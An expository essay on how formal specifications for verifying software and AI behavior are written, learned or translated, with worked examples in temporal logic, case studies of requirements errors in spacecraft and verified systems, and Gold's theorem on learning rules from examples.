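# Where formal specifications for verifying AI behavior come from

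## What a formal specification is and how it can be wrong

A formal specification states, in a language with an exact meaning, which behaviors of a system are acceptable. Engineers have long written formal specifications for microchips, compilers and aircraft software, and some researchers want them for AI systems too. A verifier is a program that checks a system against a formal specification and, in the best case, proves that the system meets it. This practice, called formal verification, is attractive because a proof covers every possible input, while a test covers only one. But the proof does not show that the specification matches what people wanted. The difference between the specification and what people wanted is called the intent gap, and it depends a good deal on where the specification comes from.

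### What a verifier proves

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure. The verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check, and outputs yes or no. A "no" typically comes with an error trace, which is a run of the system that violates the property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes a "yes" as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M satisfies the property P in environment E. Including E makes assumptions about the environment explicit.

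The English request behind P is not among the inputs. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, show what follows from this with a small example. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and an engineer turns the request into one condition, that the output is in increasing order:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

An ordinary sorting program meets the condition. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets it, because an empty list has no two elements that could be out of order. The verifier accepts both programs, and both proofs are correct.

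This specification is harder to fix than one might expect. If the engineer adds that the output must be as long as the input, the empty list is ruled out, but a program that returns a row of zeros now passes. If the engineer also requires every value in the output to occur somewhere in the input, a program given [3, 1, 2] can still return [1, 1, 1]. The specification should instead require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that each value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. The number 3 occurs once in [3, 1, 2] and not at all in the empty list, so a program that returns the empty list fails, and the verifier can report [3, 1, 2] as a counterexample. The zeros and the repeated ones fail for the same reason. For plain numbers, exactly one output is both in order and a permutation of the input.

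The two clauses may not be enough for other data. If the program sorts customer records by surname, they don't determine the order of two customers named Smith. If an office wants those two records to stay in their earlier order, a proof that the program satisfies the clauses doesn't guarantee that they will.

A specification is too weak if it accepts unwanted behavior, as the ordering condition does with the empty list, and too strong if it rejects wanted behavior. Changing one character in the repaired specification, from ≤ to <, makes it too strong. The input [2, 1, 2] then has no acceptable output, because the permutation clause requires both 2s and strict order rules them out, so no program can satisfy the specification. A specification can also have both faults. Strict order without the permutation clause accepts the empty list and rejects [1, 2, 2].

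A specification that is too strong tends to be easier to notice than one that is too weak, because the verifier rejects a good program and somebody looks at the error trace and finds nothing wrong with the program. With a specification that is too weak, the program passes with a proof. Amster and colleagues drew on a collection of 62 textbook programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, in which researchers had deliberately made the contract (the formal conditions on a program's inputs and results) disagree with its English description. All 182 altered versions still pass verification. The collection's designers intended this, so the figure doesn't measure how often such faults arise in practice, but it shows that passing the verifier is no evidence against them. Bursuc and colleagues' hand inspection of their own 2025 benchmark of verified programs does give a rate.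 According to Amster and colleagues, it found about a tenth of the specifications too weak and a further sixth poorly translated from the task.

Experts miss these things too. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the case of a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". An automated check later found that the empty list satisfies it, the same cheat as before, because the condition ran in one direction only. The repair was to replace "if" with "if and only if". (Lahiri calls a specification sound when it does not reject valid programs and complete when it does reject incorrect ones. Those are the opposites of too strong and too weak.)

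Cases where the formula contains no mistake are even harder. "Remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with the 2 gone. Each reading has a flawless formal specification, and logic gives no reason to prefer either. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Lahiri also uses "intent gap" more broadly, for the distance between what a user means and what the program does. A verifier can close the part of that gap between the specification and the program, but the part between what the user means and the specification stays open, and that part is the one at issue in verification.

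Even a better verifier cannot prove that a specification matches what people want. The proof would need a formal statement of what they want, and that statement could be wrong too. Writing a condition in two different forms and proving them equivalent does catch slips, but both forms may carry the same misunderstanding. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which is building the product right, from validation, which is building the right product. Amster and colleagues trace this distinction to Barry Boehm. A fault in the statement of what a system should do, rather than in how it was built, is called a requirements error and belongs to validation.

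### Rules about what happens over time

A robot or a car keeps running, unlike a sorting program, which runs once and stops, and its requirements usually concern the order and timing of events. A specification for such a system divides traces, which are recorded sequences of the system's states or events over time, into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses the example of a mobile robot on an office floor with a kitchen, a lab, a meeting room, a charger, a wifi router and a patch of epoxy flooring that the robot should avoid. At each moment, some basic statements, such as "the robot is in the lab", are true and the rest are false. One trace of the true statements begins with lab, charger and wifi; then lab and wifi; then kitchen and wifi; then meeting room and wifi.

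Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds rules from such statements using the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ⇒ (if … then), plus operators for time.

| Operator | Plain meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later step | G wifi: stay within wifi range |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later step | F kitchen: get to the kitchen sooner or later |
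| X p ("next") | p holds at the very next step | X room: be in the meeting room at the next step |
| p U q ("until") | q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before it | ¬kitchen U charger: keep out of the kitchen until reaching the charger, and do reach it |

The operators can be nested, so GF kitchen means that at every point a kitchen visit still lies ahead, and the robot must keep returning there. A finite recording can show that a robot broke an "always" rule, but not that it broke an "eventually" rule, because the required event might happen after the recording ends.

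Here is the tutorial's rule for the robot in English. Keep coming back to the kitchen, go to the meeting room right after each kitchen visit, recharge periodically, always stay within wifi range, and avoid the epoxy floor. And here it is in symbols, as Tumova and colleagues print it:

GF kitchen ∧ G(kitchen ⇒ X room) ∧ GF recharge ∧ G wifi ∧ ¬G epoxy

The last clause is wrong. ¬G epoxy means "it is not the case that the robot is always on the epoxy floor". A robot that starts at the charger satisfies that clause at the first step and can then stay on the epoxy forever. To keep the robot off the epoxy, the clause has to be G ¬epoxy, "always not on the epoxy". Swapping the two symbols made the specification too weak, and the mistake appears in a tutorial by specialists on how to write such rules. An error in a tutorial example is unlikely to harm anyone, but a verifier or planning program given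 that formula would apply it as written.

The clause about the meeting room has a subtler problem, because "next" depends on how time is divided into steps. In the trace above, a new step begins only when a basic statement becomes true or false, so the step after "kitchen" can be "meeting room". Tumova and colleagues note that others sample the robot's position at fixed intervals instead. With that sampling, G(kitchen ⇒ X room) is too strong. A robot that spends two samples in the kitchen violates it, because the step after the first kitchen sample is another kitchen sample.

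A system can satisfy a conditional rule trivially if the condition never occurs. For example, G(request ⇒ F response) means that every request eventually gets a response, so a robot that never registers a request satisfies it. *Specification* (Rozier, 2016) describes automated checks for this problem, which test whether part of a formula makes any difference to the result. Because these checks need no knowledge of anyone's intent, they are easy to run but catch only faults visible in the formula and the system model.

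LTL deals in statements that are true or false at each step. Speeds and distances need numbers, and signal temporal logic, or STL, supplies them. Its basic statements compare a measured signal with a threshold, and its operators carry time windows in seconds. Let d be the gap to the car ahead in metres. The plain rule "always keep at least 20 metres" is G(d ≥ 20). A more forgiving rule would let the gap shrink for a moment when another car cuts in:

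G(d < 20 ⇒ F[0,3] (d ≥ 20))

This formula means that whenever the gap falls below 20 metres, it returns to at least 20 metres within 3 seconds. STL also allows a numerical score, called robustness, for how far a signal is from breaking a rule.

The formula needs exact numbers, but few drivers think in terms of 20 metres or 3 seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour a car covers 20 metres in 0.6 seconds, so the threshold is probably too weak for a motorway. It is too strong for a queue at traffic lights, where cars stand two metres apart for a minute. The rule also sets no minimum gap during the 3-second grace period. An engineer could add speed, road surface and visibility to the formula, but each addition brings another threshold to choose. This is why there is interest in fitting such numbers to recorded driving.

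### Why AI makes the matter harder

Specification was already the slow part of verification before anyone tried to specify AI behavior. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) reports on verifying a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and calls specification "the new bottleneck" in its subtitle. Rozier reports that in a study of an automated air traffic control design, preparing the formulas and the model of the system took over 100 person-hours, while the automated checking took under 10 hours of computer time. A follow-on study of a larger space of designs needed more than 1,000 person-hours of preparation, after which each check ran for about five minutes.

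*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does verification for clients, argues that systems with a fairly definite job, like those above, are a small and unrepresentative niche. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have clean mathematical descriptions that designers and users agree on, but web browsers and word processors do not. Even PDF, which has a maintained standard and many implementations, has no agreed formal specification. PDF readers try to repair malformed documents because users blame the reader when a file will not open, and every reader repairs them a little differently. Galois spent several years formalizing the format, but its specification matched neither what existing readers do nor what the company thought they should do. In a large collection of real files, most were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

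A system whose whole purpose is open-ended behavior looks even harder to specify than a document format. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. Nobody can write a formula for "looks like a person," which is why engineers train a network on examples. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole car instead. The requirement "keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" is easy to state in STL and does not mention the network. This approach seems right where the desired result is physical and measurable, and it is probably the best argument for optimism about specifying AI systems of that sort.

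Existing methods for verifying neural networks take a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs and prove that the network maps every input in the first set to an output in the second. These methods give less help with a general-purpose chatbot, because someone would have to write down the permitted replies. Taylor Johnson raised the question of what we would verify about ChatGPT at a September 2025 seminar on specifications. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues) reports that participants at the seminar could not agree on what counts as a specification. Some meant a description of expected behavior, while others would have counted nearly any software artifact, including code. They agreed to discuss the properties a specification can have without defining the term.

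Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice hurts someone depends on who follows it and on many facts about the world, so the specification has to connect the reply to its consequences. A specification could instead forbid advice the system "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about edge cases. More generally, without a description of the world, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, while people often care about relations between inputs and outcomes. The sorting example didn't need such a description because the returned list contained everything anyone wanted from the program.

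Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose a scheme with three parts:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model. The paper ranks eight ways of getting one, from having none to encoding everything humans might want.
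- A **verifier** provides a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or failing that a bound on the probability that it does not.

For the car, the specification might be the minimum distance, and the world model would cover the brakes, the road and the other drivers. The other drivers are the hardest to model, and Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic. Engineers traditionally deal with this by letting the modelled environment do more than the real one could, but in traffic that would produce too many false alarms.

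The scheme's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues quantify that dependence. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a rule proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error probability of one in a thousand per step and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent. The calculation assumes that the rule is the one people wanted, so the intent gap is an additional source of error, and no comparable formula exists for it.

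Proofs are getting easier to produce. Epoch AI, a research group, now tests models on open mathematical conjectures by stating each one in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and asking the model to prove either the conjecture or its negation. Lean checks whether the proof is valid, but if the formal statement doesn't match the conjecture, a model can get full credit for proving a different theorem. Mathematics is the favorable case because its statements can at least be formalized. Galois expects that if proofs become abundant, people will quickly verify the compilers and microkernels, then get stuck because they have no other specifications to verify against.

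### Where a specification could come from

Rozier lists the options that were under study in 2016: training designers to write formulas, extracting formulas from English documents, mining them from existing systems, and using semi-automatic "wizards" to draw them out of an engineer through questions. None had become an industrial standard. Learning from demonstrations, which are traces that someone, usually a person, produces to show how a task should go, has since become another option. Language models have also changed the prospects for translating English into formulas.

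| Source | What it starts from | How the intent gap can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | An engineer's understanding of the task | Slips in the formula; situations the engineer never considered |
| Mining from programs | Existing code or traces of it running | The program's bugs and accidents become part of the rule |
| Inference from signals and demonstrations | Recordings of good and sometimes bad behavior | Many different rules fit the same recordings |
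| Translation by language models | A request in ordinary language | The model settles an ambiguity without asking |
| Questions put to people | Judgments about examples or formulas | People misread the question, or have no settled view |

Each of these approaches shifts the work of deciding what the specification should say to another step. Rozier remarks that when a specification is mined from code, the code has become the specification, so the question of where specifications begin is still open. Asking people doesn't always produce a ready answer. Galois describes clients who, when asked whether a specification should allow some behavior, reply that they haven't thought about that situation. In such a case there may be no prior intent for the specification to match, and the client forms one in response to the question.

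The evidence on how well these sources work varies widely in kind. Defect records from real projects can show that requirements errors happen and what they led to, but not whether another source of specifications would have prevented them. Theory can establish whether the available data, even in unlimited quantity, could single out one specification, a property called identifiability. Experiments with learning algorithms often start from a rule the researchers chose, generate traces from it and check whether the algorithm recovers it. This tests the algorithm fairly, but not whether someone might have wanted a different rule. Benchmarks for language models often have a similar gap, since somebody had to write the reference answers. Studies of people checking specifications include human readers, but usually in small groups and on short tasks. Systems in use show what companies and regulators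 are prepared to rely on, but there is rarely a comparison to show whether a different specification would have served them better.

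## Records of requirements errors in real systems

Spacecraft projects are a good source of data on requirements errors because their engineers document both the faults they find in testing and the surprises that come after launch. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) studied 387 software errors found late in development, during integration and system testing of Voyager and Galileo, two missions to the outer planets. Lutz classed a little over half of them (87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo) as safety-related, meaning that they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

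The faults in the programs came in four kinds:

- In a behavioral fault, the function is there but doesn't follow the requirements. These made up 52 percent of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo.
- In an operating fault, a required operation is missing, often a check that incoming data are reasonable.
- In a conditional fault, a condition or limit has the wrong value. Some 73 percent of conditional faults were safety-related.
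- In an interface fault, the software interacts wrongly with another part of the system.

In about half of the safety-related errors, the program didn't follow its requirements, which is the kind of error a verifier is meant to catch. But Lutz also looked for the human mistake behind each fault. Behavioral, operating and conditional faults mostly happened because someone had failed to recognize or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind, a requirement was missing. A person who misunderstands a requirement can write the misunderstanding into a formal specification as easily as into a program. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the programmers and other teams, often the systems engineers. The underlying problems were undocumented hardware behavior and interface specifications that nobody had written down or passed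 on.

Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to come from inadequate requirements, while other errors more often come from the design. The paper recommends, among other things, writing formal specifications alongside the English ones. This advice is sensible, but we can't tell from the records of two spacecraft how many of the errors it would have prevented.

### Requirements that engineers discovered late

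Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, studied the same problem after launch as well. They read 463 reports from the testing of the two Mars Exploration Rovers and 189 reports of critical anomalies on seven spacecraft in flight. They selected the reports in which someone learned something new about what the software had to do, and sorted them by how the project responded.

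| What came to light | What the project changed | Rover testing (463 reports) | Seven spacecraft in flight (189 critical reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing or incomplete requirement | The software | 46 | 11 |
| An unforeseen interaction between requirements | The operating procedures | 3 | 7 |
| A misunderstanding of a requirement | The documentation | 5 | 3 |
| A misunderstanding of a requirement | Nothing | 26 | 4 |

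These add up to 17 percent of the test reports and 13 percent of the critical reports from flight.

In one of the flight cases, an outflow of debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, making its position difficult to determine. No requirement covered that event, so the engineers wrote new ones that let the spacecraft cope with similar events. In four of the eleven flight cases in the first row, the new requirement made up for hardware that had failed or worn out, such as a damaged solar array that could not deploy correctly. It seems harsh to call that an error in the original requirements, and Lutz and Mikulski call the whole group "requirements discovery" instead.

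In the misunderstandings, by contrast, the software was right. One tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but it carried them out when it next rebooted, as its specification required. On another spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument cover. Lutz and Mikulski argue that such false alarms deserve attention because behavior that surprises a tester may later surprise an operator. Similar misunderstandings can occur when people are asked to approve a specification, since a person can approve a rule while expecting something else from it.

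### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket began to break up about half a minute after its launch in 1996. Easterbrook (2005) describes the sequence in lecture slides. The rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its motion, ran software from the older Ariane 4. One routine, which aligned the system before launch, kept running for a while afterwards in case of a hold late in the countdown. During the flight, a number in that routine grew too large for the space allotted to it. The unit treated this overflow as a random hardware failure and shut down so that a backup could take over, but the backup ran the same software. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles all the way over.

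The engineers had a reason for each decision that led to the failure. Analysis for Ariane 4 had shown that the overflow was physically impossible on that rocket. They had left out code for handling it to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent. They also thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

Peter Ladkin calls the Ariane 5 accident a requirements error, in an analysis quoted in Johnson and Holloway's *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures*. The software depended on a number staying within a certain range, which it did on Ariane 4. Nobody carried that condition over into the requirements for Ariane 5, whose planned flight path violated it.

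In the notation E, M ⊨ P, the program M had not changed, but its environment E had, so a correct proof for Ariane 4 would not have applied to Ariane 5. Formal verification might still have helped, because proving that the number never overflows requires a written assumption about its range. If that assumption had been attached to the code, someone could have checked it against the new flight path, which other Ariane 5 documents described.

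### The 90 percent claim

Ladkin remarks in passing that a requirements error is no surprise, since such errors cause over 90 percent of failures in safety-critical systems, "according to a JPL study that has become folklore". If Ladkin meant the study by Lutz, who worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), it doesn't support the claim, because Lutz counted errors that engineers caught before launch, not failures in service.

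Other counts are much lower. Johnson and Holloway cite a review in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive attributed 40 percent of process-control incidents to requirements. Otto Vinter analyzed more than 1,000 bug reports from embedded systems and attributed 24 percent to requirements. Boris Beizer found 8 percent in more than 16,000 reports from US government-funded projects. NASA slides from 2016 on software change requests list coding faults, requirements faults and data problems as the three dominant types. In those records, coding, interface and integration faults together were nearly as common as requirements and design faults, or more common.

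Part of the spread comes from how people classify the reports. Vinter used nine top-level categories and Beizer several dozen, and Johnson and Holloway think this explains the gap between their results better than any difference in the quality of the requirements. They illustrate the problem with an engine that lost its fuel supply minutes after takeoff from Launceston, Tasmania, in October 2002. Both redundant channels of the engine's electronic controller had failed. One had errors in unused memory that the engineers had filled with ones, and the other had cracked solder joints.

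An analyst could call this a requirements error, because the programmers had assumed too much about the conditions the memory would face. Another could say that the system was required to tolerate such errors and that testing had missed the violation. The hardware design was also at fault, since both channels used the same type of resistor pack and were vulnerable to the same changes in temperature. After an accident, an analyst can nearly always think of a requirement that would have prevented it, so one who counts every such case will find requirements errors almost everywhere.

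These counts also cover only faults that somebody noticed and wrote up. They leave out correct requirements and faulty ones that never caused trouble. Vinter's 24 percent is a share of bug reports, not the chance that a particular requirement is wrong. The records support a weaker claim than the 90 percent one. Requirements errors are common in safety-critical systems, and in Lutz's data they caused more of the dangerous errors than of the harmless ones.

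### Bugs in systems with proofs

A proof rules out disagreements between a program and its specification, so the bugs that remain in a verified system show what else can go wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 such bugs, found during a search of more than eight months in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research systems that keep copies of data on several servers, and their builders had proved that the copies stay consistent in a precisely defined sense.

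| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code around the verified part | 11 | Chapar's servers relied on a network service that can lose or duplicate messages |

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the notoriously hard-to-get-right algorithms by which the servers coordinate. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, with at least one in each. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked as intended.

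The 11 bugs in the surrounding code could also count as specification faults on a broad reading. Each verified part relied on assumptions about the code around it, which belong to E in E, M ⊨ P, and in these cases the assumptions were false. For example, Verdi's server code was written as if each client request would arrive in one piece, so the server crashed when only part of a request arrived.

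The tool bugs could have had the worst consequences. IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that made its prover crash. The build tool did not detect the crash, so it accepted any program, even one containing a false assertion. The fault was in the auxiliary software, and the search found no critical bug in the part that reasons about proofs. The newsletter *Computer Things* also rates bugs in a theorem prover itself as much rarer than any other way for verified code to go wrong.

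The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it didn't require the server to discard duplicate requests. If a client asks a counter to add one and the network delivers the request twice, most applications expect the counter to go up by one. IronFleet's server had code to discard the duplicate, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the combination allowed a single "add one" to leave the counter at any value.

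IronFleet's developers confirmed this but did not agree that it was a bug. They said they had known about the gap, that their definition of consistency didn't include handling each request exactly once, and that the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code. A proof could not settle this dispute because it is about what the system was supposed to do.

The other specification bug was a slip in a Chapar test program in which one user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. Anyone who can see the message should also be able to see the photo. The program was meant to check for the message and, if it was there, check for the photo. Instead, it checked for the message again, so the second check could never fail.

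Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample, and they can't say how many bugs they missed. A later search suggests that other systems have faulty specifications too. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues built IronSpec, a set of techniques for testing specifications, and tried it on 14 specifications. Six of these came from real verified software, and those six contained ten bugs in total, with at least one in each.

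### Recent cases

Even in cryptography, where published standards say exactly what the code should compute, copying a standard into a formal language leaves room for mistakes. Symbolic Software (2026) describes one in libcrux, a verified library from the company Cryspen. The library includes ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging secret keys. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to d bits to save space. To restore one, the program multiplies the short number x by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually round like this by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder:

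(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

The formal specification in libcrux always added 1664 instead of 2^(d−1). For d = 4 and x = 0, the correct result is 8/16, which rounds down to 0, but the specification gave 1664/16, or 104. Half of 3329, rounded down, is 1664, which is the right number to add when dividing by 3329. The program does that division when it shortens numbers, so somebody probably carried 1664 over from there.

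Symbolic Software found the mistake in the first version of the file. Finished proofs would have shown that the code computes the wrong function. Symbolic Software is a critic of Cryspen, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language made for verification. In FrodoKEM, a key-exchange scheme, one routine always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the scheme's smallest settings. All the proofs succeeded, and the tests for the smallest settings passed. Only tests with known answers for the larger settings exposed the mistake. The paper calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. But the proofs it mentions for this routine rule out run-time errors, such as a number overflowing its storage, and a routine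 without those errors can still pack the wrong number of bits. It may be more accurate to say that this part had no specification of what it should compute.

The theorem can also be correct and cover less than its readers assume. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language of that name, presented an AI-made version of zlib, a widely used compression library, along with this theorem:

decompress(compress(data)) = data, for all data within the size limit

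The theorem is useful because it means that nobody loses data by compressing it. But it doesn't require any compression, so two programs that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Such programs would presumably fail zlib's test suite, which the conversion passed. The theorem also covers only files that the compressor produced, while a decompressor on the internet has to handle files from anyone.

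*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a post on kirancodes.me, describes a researcher's tests of the verified zlib on automatically generated inputs. In 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors. The researcher did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. The other, which the post attributes to "a missing specification", allowed an input to stop the program from working.

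Requirements errors also occur in mathematics. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a solution to problem 124 on a list of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Lean checked the proof. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean community's chat whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement. According to an account quoted on Hacker News, Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them, and without that condition the answer follows from a known result. The formal statement left out the condition because Erdős had. Nobody had noticed the omission until Aristotle solved the easier version within hours, and the ease of the solution exposed it.

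*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits formal specifications for programming tasks in Lean and lists many faulty ones. One, for an encryption task, shifts letters in the wrong direction, so it describes decryption. Another requires the smallest prime where the task called for the largest. Two are impossible to satisfy for negative inputs, and another doesn't specify how often each value should occur, much like the early attempts to specify the sorting program.

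### What was left out

A reader can find a wrong condition in a specification by comparing it with the standard, as happened with the rounding constant. When a specification omits a requirement, there is no line to compare and nothing for a verifier to check. IronFleet, for example, passed verification both with and without its duplicate handling.

Omissions were common in the systems that engineers observed in operation. Of the 25 critical flight reports that Lutz and Mikulski singled out, 18 led to a requirement that nobody had written down before. NASA (2023) compiled 55 serious software incidents in aerospace and attributed 40 percent of the errors to missing code, a category that includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations. By contrast, of fifteen consecutive entries on the Lean audit's list, nine are labeled "wrong semantics" and four are labeled as missing a constraint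 or clause. The difference may come partly from how people searched. An auditor reads the conditions that are written down, while a spacecraft in flight can encounter situations that the specification omits. Audits of specifications therefore probably miss many omissions.

Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that searches for missing requirements by disabling random pieces of a program and checking whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be missing a requirement. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find the missing rule about duplicates. But this method can find a missing requirement only if the program already meets it. If IronFleet's developers had forgotten about duplicates altogether, there would have been no code to disable. The method would not have helped with the spacecraft that lost its bearings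 in the debris, since neither its requirements nor its software allowed for the event.

None of these records covers a specification that a program learned from data. The spacecraft cases suggest that learning could have caught some omissions but not others. A program that looked for patterns in recordings of Ariane 4 flights might well have found that the number that later caused the failure stayed within a certain range. Engineers could then have compared that range with Ariane 5's flight path. But no method could have learned how the spacecraft should respond to debris from recordings made before the debris appeared.

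## What theory says examples can determine

Many different rules fit any collection of examples, and a program that learns a specification has to choose one of them. If no amount of data can settle the choice, a better program won't help. Mathematicians have worked out what several kinds of data can determine.

### Three acceptable shifts

Take a robot that carries objects around a building. At each step it picks up an object (pickup), delivers one (deliver) or does neither (pause). A trace is one complete shift, so "eventually" means before the shift ends. LTL over traces that end goes by the name LTLf. The robot's owner has watched three shifts and found them all acceptable:

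1. pickup, deliver
2. pickup, deliver, pickup, deliver
3. pickup, pause, deliver

All the rules below fit these shifts. Each is stricter than the one above it.

| Rule | Formula | A shift it accepts but the next rule rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | true | pickup |
| Delivery: every pickup leads to a later delivery | G(pickup ⇒ F deliver) | pickup, pickup, deliver |
| One at a time: there is also no second pickup before that delivery | G(pickup ⇒ X(¬pickup U deliver)) | deliver |
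| Alternation: there is also no delivery without its own pickup | The formula above with two more clauses | pickup, deliver, three times over |
| Only these three shifts | A list of the three | |

The one-at-a-time rule comes from *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), which describes a program that queries a user about traces on which candidate rules disagree.

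Suppose the owner wants this rule. Further acceptable shifts can then rule out the stricter ones. The list of three fails when a different acceptable shift occurs, and alternation fails when the robot starts a shift with an object already on board and delivers it. But no number of acceptable shifts can rule out a looser rule, such as "anything is allowed", because a looser rule accepts everything the right rule accepts. Acceptable examples can therefore expose a specification that is too strong, but they cannot expose one that is only too weak.

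A rejected shift rules out looser rules instead. If the owner rejects "pickup, pickup, deliver", that eliminates "anything is allowed" and the delivery rule, leaving the three stricter rules. But rejected examples are often hard to get. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) points out that collecting them from self-driving cars could mean hitting pedestrians.

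### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold worked out what a learner can and cannot learn from acceptable examples alone. Gold studied languages, but a language here is just a set of strings, much as a specification is a set of traces. Johnson (2004) explains the work clearly in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. The learner sees acceptable examples one at a time, and every acceptable example eventually appears. After each one, the learner guesses the rule. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right guess and never changes it, even if it doesn't know that it has settled.

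These terms are generous, but success can still be impossible. Suppose the robot makes only complete round trips, a pickup and then a delivery, so that a shift is just a number of trips. The owner has in mind either some limit ("at most one trip", "at most two trips" and so on) or no limit. An adversary who chooses the examples can defeat any learner:

1. Show shifts of one trip until the learner guesses "at most one". If it never does, it has failed, because it has seen every shift that this rule allows and still not found the rule.
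2. Then show shifts of one and two trips until the learner guesses "at most two".
3. Carry on with three trips, then four, and so on.

If the learner stalls at some limit, it fails to learn that limit. If it never stalls, it sees shifts of every length. The true rule is then "no limit", but the learner has gone back to a wrong guess infinitely often.

Two simple learners show the dilemma. One always guesses that the limit is the largest number of trips seen so far. It eventually gets every limit right but never settles on "no limit". The other guesses "no limit" from the start and can never discover a limit, because no acceptable shift contradicts that guess. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that a learner can identify any collection of finite sets from acceptable examples, but not if the collection also includes an infinite set in the way "no limit" does here. LTLf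 can express all these limits, and Roy and colleagues note that Gold's result applies to it.

Johnson wrote partly to correct psychologists and philosophers who thought that the theorem concerns only unbiased learners. The proof assumes nothing about how the learner chooses its guesses, so the theorem also applies to learners that prefer simple or strict rules. Narrowing the list of candidate rules can make learning possible. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which lists are learnable. Roughly, each rule needs a telltale, which is a finite set of examples that the rule accepts but no stricter rule on the list accepts in full. For example, a shift of five trips is a telltale for "at most five", but "no limit" has no telltale because any finite set of shifts fits some limit.

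Every finite list of candidates passes Angluin's test. But *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) points out that nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough. If the only candidates are "at most five" and "no limit", the learner can guess "at most five" until a sixth trip appears, but no number of shifts with five or fewer trips rules out a later shift with more.

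The result changes when the learner sees both acceptable and unacceptable strings, labelled as such. According to Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, acceptable examples alone are not enough to learn even the regular languages, a fairly simple class, while labelled examples are enough to learn the much larger class of context-sensitive languages. The learner can go down a list of candidate languages and guess the first one that fits every example so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the right one misclassifies some string, and the learner rules that candidate out when the string arrives with its label.

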